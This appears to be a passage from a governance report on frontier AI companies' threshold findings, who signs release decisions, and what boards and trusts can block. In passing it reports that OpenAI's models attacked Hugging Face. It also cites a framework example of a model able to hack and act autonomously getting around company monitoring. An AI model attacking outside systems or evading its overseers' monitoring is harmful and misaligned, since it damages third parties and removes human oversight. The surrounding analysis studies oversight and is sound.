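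The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company wrote that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

At 1.97 times the baseline rate, a company makes about 23.6 months of baseline progress in a year, compared with 24 months at the threshold. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough for that gap to matter. "Less than a factor of 2" would have been true of 1.2 as well as 1.97, so a reader of the public report couldn't tell whether the figure was close to 2 or well below it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

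METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. The evaluators also thought it plausible, but did not find, that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

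METR had both the internal report and extensive non-public data for its review of automated research, but only the internal report when it reviewed a different part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In that second review, the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but had little means of checking the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

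### The October evidence

In a wider assessment, also published on November 5, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October rather than July. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

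The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Brinsa gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

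With numbers like these, the finding depends on where the burden of proof lies. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither shows that progress has doubled nor rules it out, because it includes values well below and well above 2. A company with this result would report that it is below the threshold if it had to show a crossing, but would send the case to the higher approver if it had to rule one out.

METR compared October's pace with the company's earlier pace, but the policy also requires a comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and other factors caused a fifth of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. The actual pace would then be about 1.7 times the policy's baseline, and Anthropic would need a pace of about 2.4 to reach double.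 This calculation is rough because the 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate, but it shows how people can agree that progress has doubled and still disagree about whether the company has met the threshold.

METR's staff read the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This was her own view in November, so it doesn't contradict her colleagues' view of the July models.

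### November 2026: a finding about future models

Anthropic announced its own finding in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. The amended prospectus also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

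On November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from observations of its current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

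The day before, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing its tests and risks) that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's overall progress. But they make it harder to say what has crossed the threshold. An approval rule for "a model above the threshold" may not apply to Mythos 5.2, and the finding may rest on models that don't exist yet.

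### Should a forecast be enough?

The best reason to accept forecasts is that measured progress lags behind the research that causes it. Suppose a company's research doubles in pace in January. The first model to benefit is ready in June, and staff need two more models, the last in November, to tell a lasting change from a lucky jump. By then the company has made 20 months of progress at the old pace in only ten months. If it waits for these measurements, it cannot start preparing its safeguards until November.

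Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration suggests that this problem is real, as does the rise in estimates as newer models became available. Mowshowitz traces an increase from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. He argues that with public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

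Like the forecast rule for training runs, a finding based on expectations lets a company involve the right approver before it trains the model.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts of future models' results. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's RSO, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* had already described Risk Reports in general as valuable but largely reliant on self-reporting.

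Even well-informed people can also make badly wrong forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In 2024, Anthropic conceded that it could not use its techniques to predict confidently how much further it could scale up a model before the model reached a threshold. It relied on past observations and rough predictions instead.

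This objection is strongest when a company uses a secret forecast to conclude that it is below a threshold, because it then avoids extra scrutiny and nobody can tell whether it should have. If the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold, it takes on extra duties, and a mistake mostly wastes its time and money. Anthropic concluded in November that it had crossed a threshold, so the secrecy is less worrying than it would have been in August. The finding wasn't entirely against the company's interests, though, because news that AI is about to double its rate of progress might attract investors.

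A reasonable rule would let a forecast establish that a threshold has been crossed, but never rule out a crossing by itself. A company could also give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator, who would compare them with the results once the models existed. Anthropic had already shown METR some of its forecasts, so this would not require a new kind of access. After a few models, the evaluator could report whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low, without revealing the company's methods. The November finding has no such record, but Anthropic could at least publish how much acceleration it expects and by what date.

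## Which executives sign, company by company

After a threshold finding, someone still has to approve training, using or releasing the model, and at the leading companies that is usually an executive. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose safety policies cover accountability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Some of these policies name the officers who decide, while others refer only to "leadership".

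### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the RSO approve each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Crossing a capability threshold doesn't add an approver, but the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve the report if a marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same danger.

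Anthropic made these arguments possible when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations on its own, and the extra approvals are a check on the discretion this gives it.

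One advantage of this approval rule is that the executives know what argument they are relying on before they decide, so nobody has to wait for test results to learn who should sign. But the executives control how the argument is written. If they believe that a model's risk is moderate and that a rival's model is just as risky, they can keep the decision to themselves by describing the risk as low. The policy doesn't define "major", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, so one of the two executives who would lose the final say decides whether they lose it.

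A disclosure rule narrows this gap a little. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies even partly on a marginal risk argument, its report must compare the company's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A board member might notice from the report that the argument mattered more than the executives admitted, but only after the executives had approved the report.

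Timing is another weak point because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. Suppose Anthropic publishes one in August and releases a much stronger model in October. It must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't specify who approves the analysis, or whether a marginal risk argument in it would need to involve the board and the LTBT. The RSO's general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions probably applies.

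The policy also doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. On the natural reading, either can block a decision by refusing to sign. The strength of the RSO's veto depends on who can replace the RSO, whom the policy describes only as a designated member of staff.

At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. A board member must receive any complaint about the RSO, but the policy has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive.

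### OpenAI

OpenAI still works under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, though it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Staff first compile a report on what a model can do. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. If it has, the SAG reads a second report on the safeguards. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives.

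"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. The chair settles the group's decisions. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which the framework says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither has to approve a release in advance.

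OpenAI's framework gives the same person the final decision on a model that meets the High threshold and on one that meets the higher Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had found to meet the Critical threshold for cyber ability.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. It counts a risk as severe if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although the dollar figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred, the newer document refers readers to the older one for the details of who approves deployment. It does add oversight of these risks in Europe by the board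 of OpenAI Ireland Limited, but it gives that board no explicit power to block a release. It also commits the company to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably change that, which would help anyone who reviews the decision later.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI follows its own approval chain. OpenAI didn't say who made the decision in either its first announcement about Astra or its later one about the training pause.

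| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds | Internal specialists draft; chief executive and RSO judge the assessment | SAG, from staff reports |
| Who consents | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designee |
| Who is told | Board and LTBT, after approval; at least 200 staff see the full report | SSC can see the process and ask for reports; staff can request a summary |
| Who can stop | Chief executive and RSO, by withholding approval | Leadership; the board, by reversing a decision; safety, security and research teams, during an alarm |
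| Does the approver change at a higher threshold? | No, but a major marginal risk argument adds the board and the LTBT | No |

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The quality of the SAG's work depends on the evidence it receives, and in August 2026 a dispute broke out over who was preparing that evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The shutdown came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

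"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial on August 18 and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

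Both sides accept that different leaders are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. This matters for approval because some dangers appear only when someone considers the risks together. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each write an accurate report and miss this danger.

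Jain or the SAG could still combine the reports, so splitting the work didn't necessarily leave that task undone. The split probably didn't breach the framework either, because the framework assigns duties to the SAG and the leader of the safety organisation, not to a preparedness team. But the SAG would have to do more of the combining itself.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

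The other five companies' 2025 policies have less to say about procedure. Later revisions may have moved some of these decisions.

| Company | Who decides | What a higher threshold or risk level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | General release requires that body to accept a safety case |
| Meta | A "leadership team" | No release at the high level; development stops at the critical level |
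| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | More review and stronger safeguards before deployment |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment |
| xAI | Each risk has an owner responsible for reducing it | Limits apply to how the model behaves more than to what it is able to do |

At Google DeepMind and Amazon, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a more senior review. The process is less circular than it was for the March training run, because the company tests the model before deciding on release and so knows in time whose approval it needs. But the senior reviewers depend on whoever makes the finding.

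### One hard case under seven policies

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Its tests can't rule out that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The filters meant to block such help work well in English but not yet in other languages. A rival is expected to release a comparable model in two weeks, and the sales team wants to release first.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to sign, which would be awkward because filters that work only in English would presumably fall short of the ASL-3 protections Anthropic promises to maintain. They could wait for filters in the other languages or conclude that the model is below the threshold. If they argued instead that their model adds almost no danger beyond the rival's, they would also need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic defines a marginal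 risk argument in terms of dangers "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and it's unclear whether that includes a model the rival has not yet released.

Anthropic's policy also commits it to delay in some cases that depend on competitors, but these commitments would probably not help here. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which is plainly not so. Another requires it to match its rivals' safety measures, but only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety. Both cover only models above the threshold for automated AI research, so they would not cover a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the same two executives.

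At OpenAI, the SAG would probably treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has done this before when it could not rule out a crossing, but doesn't commit it to doing so again. The SAG could recommend release only if it was confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so with half the filters missing it ought to refuse. The chief executive could then overrule the SAG if they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

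How much room that leaves depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a little harsh, since the framework does require safeguards and a written assessment of the remaining risk. But a chief executive could decide that filters in one language are sufficient without contradicting any number in the framework.

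OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it has rigorously confirmed that the competitor has developed or released a system above the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. Rumours of a launch in two weeks would not be enough. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is doing so, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are demanding, arguably more so than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met them, whereas Anthropic's executives would need two other bodies to agree.

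The remaining policies give quite different results:

- Google DeepMind's governance body would have to accept a safety case with an obvious hole in it. The company has also warned that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures, so the rival's conduct could come in that way.
- Meta's leadership team would decide. Its critical level is for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release could lower the rating of Meta's own model without anyone making it safer.
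- Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, would have to be satisfied that safeguards had brought the risk down to low or medium. Half-built filters would make that difficult.
- Amazon's evaluators report to senior leadership when a test exceeds a threshold. A test that merely fails to rule out the ability may not trigger that report, in which case leadership might never consider the safeguards.
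- xAI's policy sets a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests answered. If the test requests were all in English, the model could pass.

The same model could therefore need the agreement of two bodies outside management at Anthropic, if the executives relied on the rival's launch, but one person's signature at OpenAI. At Amazon, it might not reach senior leadership as a safety problem.

### Should executives decide?

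Executives usually know more than the board about which tests are weak and which safeguards are nearly ready. Anthropic's early policy involved the board in approving tests in advance. The company dropped this in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

Executives can also act quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced the next day that it was pausing some of the work. This speed is mainly a reason to let executives stop work, because a release can usually wait a week for a second opinion. However, a model that finds software flaws could help defenders repair them before attackers exploit them, so each week of delay may leave some systems exposed.

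Naming one decision-maker also makes it harder to spread the blame. If nine people approve a release, each can say that the other eight seemed confident. Naming one person helps less when a policy lets the chief executive delegate the decision, or when the company announces what "we" concluded without saying who decided.

The main argument against executive approval is that the company receives most of the gains from a release but bears only part of the possible harm. Suppose that releasing two weeks early is worth $50 million to the company and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so the early release is a bad idea. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $2 billion, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it comes out $30 million ahead on average. An honest executive who looks after shareholders would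 sign, and so would a board that saw its job the same way. Moving the decision up a level helps only if the people there also count the $8 billion in harm that would fall on others.

Pressure can also change what experts are willing to say. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. Their managers, who knew that NASA was unhappy with this advice, overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The engineers could advise but had no veto. OpenAI's SAG is in a similar position, and its members also depend on leadership for reappointment, so a member who objects often may not be reappointed.

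A second signature, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer's, adds protection only if that person is willing to refuse when the chief executive wants to approve.

Executives also influence what their superiors learn. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but only if it knows about it. Anthropic does better in one respect, because its board and the LTBT see specialists' objections. By then, however, the company may already have announced a launch date, which would make a reversal embarrassing.

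A modest change would be to require the board's consent before executives went ahead with a release that the SAG had recommended against, or that Anthropic's specialists had objected to in writing. The rule would not be circular, because the company would know about the objection before the decision. Undisputed releases would be as quick as they are now. But executives could avoid the board by discouraging objections, so the rule would work much better if they couldn't choose or remove the people entitled to object.

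## What boards and trusts can stop

A board can't object to a release it doesn't know about, and an objection after the launch may come too late. AI companies give the bodies above their executives very different powers. The main differences are when each body can act and what happens if it does nothing.

### Four kinds of power

Prior consent is the strongest power, because the company can't proceed until the body agrees. Under a veto with a time limit, executives announce their plan and go ahead after a set number of days unless the body objects. Under a power of reversal, they go ahead at once and the body can undo their decision later. A body that executives merely inform can ask questions and protest, but can't block anything.

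Suppose a board needs ten days to read a report, question the people who wrote it and conclude that a model should not be on sale. If the company needs the board's consent, the model never goes on sale. A 14-day veto period works equally well, but a five-day one ends before the board has decided. If the board can only reverse a release, customers have the model for ten days. That may be tolerable if the model runs on the company's own servers, but if the company has published the weights, the reversal achieves almost nothing.

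Of the four arrangements, only prior consent stops a release when the board says nothing. Executives who need consent therefore have a reason to answer the board's questions quickly, while those who face only a possible reversal may gain by answering slowly. However, an overworked board with a right of consent also delays harmless releases.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, had executives make safety decisions but let the board overturn them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

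The following year, the company added a check at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the SSC as an independent board committee that, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. This power is a veto rather than a right of consent, because a launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

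In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a memorandum with California's attorney general placed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) inside the non-profit and let the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

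That last provision avoids the circularity of a rule based on thresholds. The committee can halt a release without a finding that the model is dangerous, even if executives have found it safe. But halting a release doesn't stop the training that comes before it or prevent staff from using the model inside the company.

The committee is also not fully independent. Many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board as well, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation owns 26 percent of the business, so a release that adds $10 billion to the company's value adds $2.6 billion to the value of the foundation's stake. OpenAI has kept some directors more separate from the business. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who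 joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

OpenAI's 2024 update reports that the committee reviewed the safety tests of o1, a reasoning model, but mentions no delay. The number of delays would be a poor measure of the committee's influence anyway, because executives who expect a refusal may fix a model before the committee sees it, and a company can describe a forced delay as an ordinary change of schedule. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee helped decide to pause some of the work on Astra. It would be more informative if OpenAI published how often the committee asked for changes and whether it got them.

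### Anthropic's exception for marginal risk

The board and the LTBT normally receive a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. However, both must explicitly approve any decision in which a marginal risk argument plays a major role. Anthropic's scaling policy gives them no other right of consent over risk decisions.

The RSO interprets the policy, and so probably decides whether the marginal-risk argument's role is major. The clause on redactions is better designed, because the board or the LTBT can make the finding without the executives' agreement. Anthropic could use the same wording for marginal risk, so that the executives could no longer keep a decision to themselves by calling their own argument minor.

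Changing only the wording would create another problem. If the trust received an approved report and found that the argument had played a major role, the executives would have lacked the authority to approve it. The rule for the March training run had the same fault. Anthropic could avoid it by sending the finished report to both bodies two weeks before the approval takes effect and letting either take over the decision during that time. With two to four reports a year, the delay would be modest.

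A Risk Report covers models that the company has already released, so refusing to approve it can at best reverse those releases. The policy doesn't specify what happens to the models if the board or the trust refuses.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer could notice that the executives had skipped a required approval, though perhaps many months after the decision.

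| Body | Must it consent first? | Can it block a release? | Can it reverse one? | What do executives tell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | No | Yes, by delaying it | Yes | Periodic safety briefings |
| OpenAI's SSC | No | Yes, even if the model meets the thresholds | The stated power is to delay or halt | Safety results for major releases |
| Anthropic's board | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | Only by refusing that consent | Not under the scaling policy, though a board can generally overrule its managers | The Risk Report and staff comments, after approval |
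| Anthropic's LTBT | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | Only by refusing that consent | No, though it can replace directors | The same, plus regular briefings |

### Formal and real authority

A board or trust with a strong formal power may still approve whatever executives send it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

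"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models an overseer who has the formal right to choose a project and a subordinate who can propose one. Both can spend effort finding out which projects are good, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the overseer learns enough, the overseer chooses the project they prefer. If only the subordinate does, the overseer accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough. If the overseer is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E)·e. With E at 20 percent and e at 90 percent, that is 72 percent of the time, although the overseer could overrule every proposal.

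A board might oversee 20 releases, two of which it would stop if it knew everything the executives know. If it has enough information of its own in 20 percent of cases, it stops 0.4 of those two on average. At 60 percent, it stops 1.2. Giving the board a veto instead of the power to reverse releases would let it stop the bad releases it recognises before they do any harm, but wouldn't by itself help it recognise more of them.

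A right of consent can improve the board's information too, if the board is willing to use that right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed overseer approves the subordinate's proposal because it is probably acceptable. A board could instead refuse to approve anything until it understood the evidence, and executives who wanted a launch would then have to explain it. A board that hears about decisions afterwards doesn't have this bargaining power.

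Executives also influence how much the board knows, because they choose what goes into its papers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's leadership now briefs the SSC on major releases. The committee also hears from the company's safety and security teams, which helps if they can speak freely. Anthropic's board receives the specialists' written comments and quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy. Both arrangements still rely on people whom the executives can promote or dismiss, so a small technical staff answering only to the board would probably add more than another briefing.

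In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer oversight leads subordinates to put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. Similarly, specialists in an AI company might write a thinner risk assessment if they expect the board's staff to redo it. This seems a smaller danger than an uninformed board, since everyone else would still rely mainly on the specialists' assessment.

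### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Real authority has sources other than information. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors also pressed for his return. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

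The board could keep its decision only by risking the company, because the company's value lay largely in people who could resign and money that investors could withhold. Its opponents therefore didn't have to challenge its authority in court. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to resist a board that puts the mission ahead of profit.

People disagree about whether the crisis was a test of safety oversight. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal backfired, since it nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left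 to start possible competitors.

Even if Fried and Reiter's account is right, the 2023 crisis is better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about delaying a product. A board that holds back one model for a month, with a written list of what the company must fix, gives employees much less reason to resign. But if the executives ignored the delay, the board would have to threaten to dismiss them, and they would remember that the 2023 dismissal was reversed. A delay is therefore easier to enforce if someone outside the company will also act when it is ignored. OpenAI's committee may have some outside support, because its power to halt a release is part of an agreement with a state attorney general.

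### Who elects Anthropic's board

The power to appoint and remove directors works more slowly than a veto, but it affects how directors use all their other powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how the trust and the founders divide this power. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

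Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' share works. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. It disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, ordinary shareholders generally can't change the result of any vote, because together they hold at most 49.9 percent of the votes.

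The trust has a narrow majority, filling four of seven seats. It first had a majority in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided whether a release went ahead if the trust's three directors had opposed it and the other three had supported it.

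The vacancy shows how little room for error a one-seat majority leaves. It wasn't a defect in the design, since the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that one board seat carries additional approval requirements under the new charter. If someone else can hold up the appointment of the trust's fourth director, the trust doesn't fully control its majority.

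Electing directors is also an awkward way to stop a particular model. The trustees would have to learn of the plan, persuade their directors or replace them, and wait for the board to meet and overrule the executives. That may take too long if the launch is two weeks away. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust does get advance notice of a few major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so it could ask its directors to intervene in those cases.

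The executives who sign Risk Reports are well protected by comparison. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO are co-founders and belong to the group that holds the 50.1 percent vote. Founders' votes can't remove the trust's directors, and a united board majority could still dismiss either executive. But the other three directors effectively owe their seats to a group that includes the two people whose decisions they oversee.

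In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust appointed both. Because the trust controls most of the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The structure that protects the board from investors therefore also gives management a larger role in choosing some directors.

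### Is the trust strong enough?

Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy Anthropic's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement with its share documents, which answers part of the complaint. But Sharma notes that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of a defined pool of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, very few investors could do this, so enforcement depends mostly on the company, the founders and the trustees.

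Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote on certain limited matters. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's staff could help overrule the trust by voting.

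Fried and Reiter see a reason for such an escape route. They use "guardians" for people who can override investors in the name of a mission and whom investors can't replace. The only example they found before OpenAI and Anthropic was the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the fight that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, so the board had brought about the outcome it opposed.

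Fried and Reiter warn that guardians can do too much, as well as give in to investors, which is the more common worry. They argue that letting a large majority of investors remove guardians limits the damage, but accept that it also makes guardians less able to protect the public. Two failures, one of them at an ice cream company, are weak evidence about AI companies, but the Ben & Jerry's case does suggest that guardians should have narrow, well-defined powers. A trust that could only delay a release, for a limited time and for stated safety reasons, would have fewer ways to harm investors, so they would have less reason to demand a way to abolish it.

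Anthropic's case for the trust rests largely on the trustees' independence. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose influence over the board grows over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, traces it to the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The trustees choose their own successors, so management doesn't appoint the people who oversee it, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

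Independence from investors doesn't give the trustees the knowledge to challenge a risk assessment. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, though Stubbs advises the government on technical questions of national security and could probably tell a weak argument from a strong one. The other trustees could judge whether a company was ignoring its own rules, which takes less technical knowledge than judging a model.

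The trust's first serious refusal would probably be expensive. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that they know whether they can afford to say no. Anthropic's cash would not be the main obstacle. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion, so losing the entire quarter's revenue would use up about 13 percent of the cash. A delay would lose less than that because customers would keep paying for older models.

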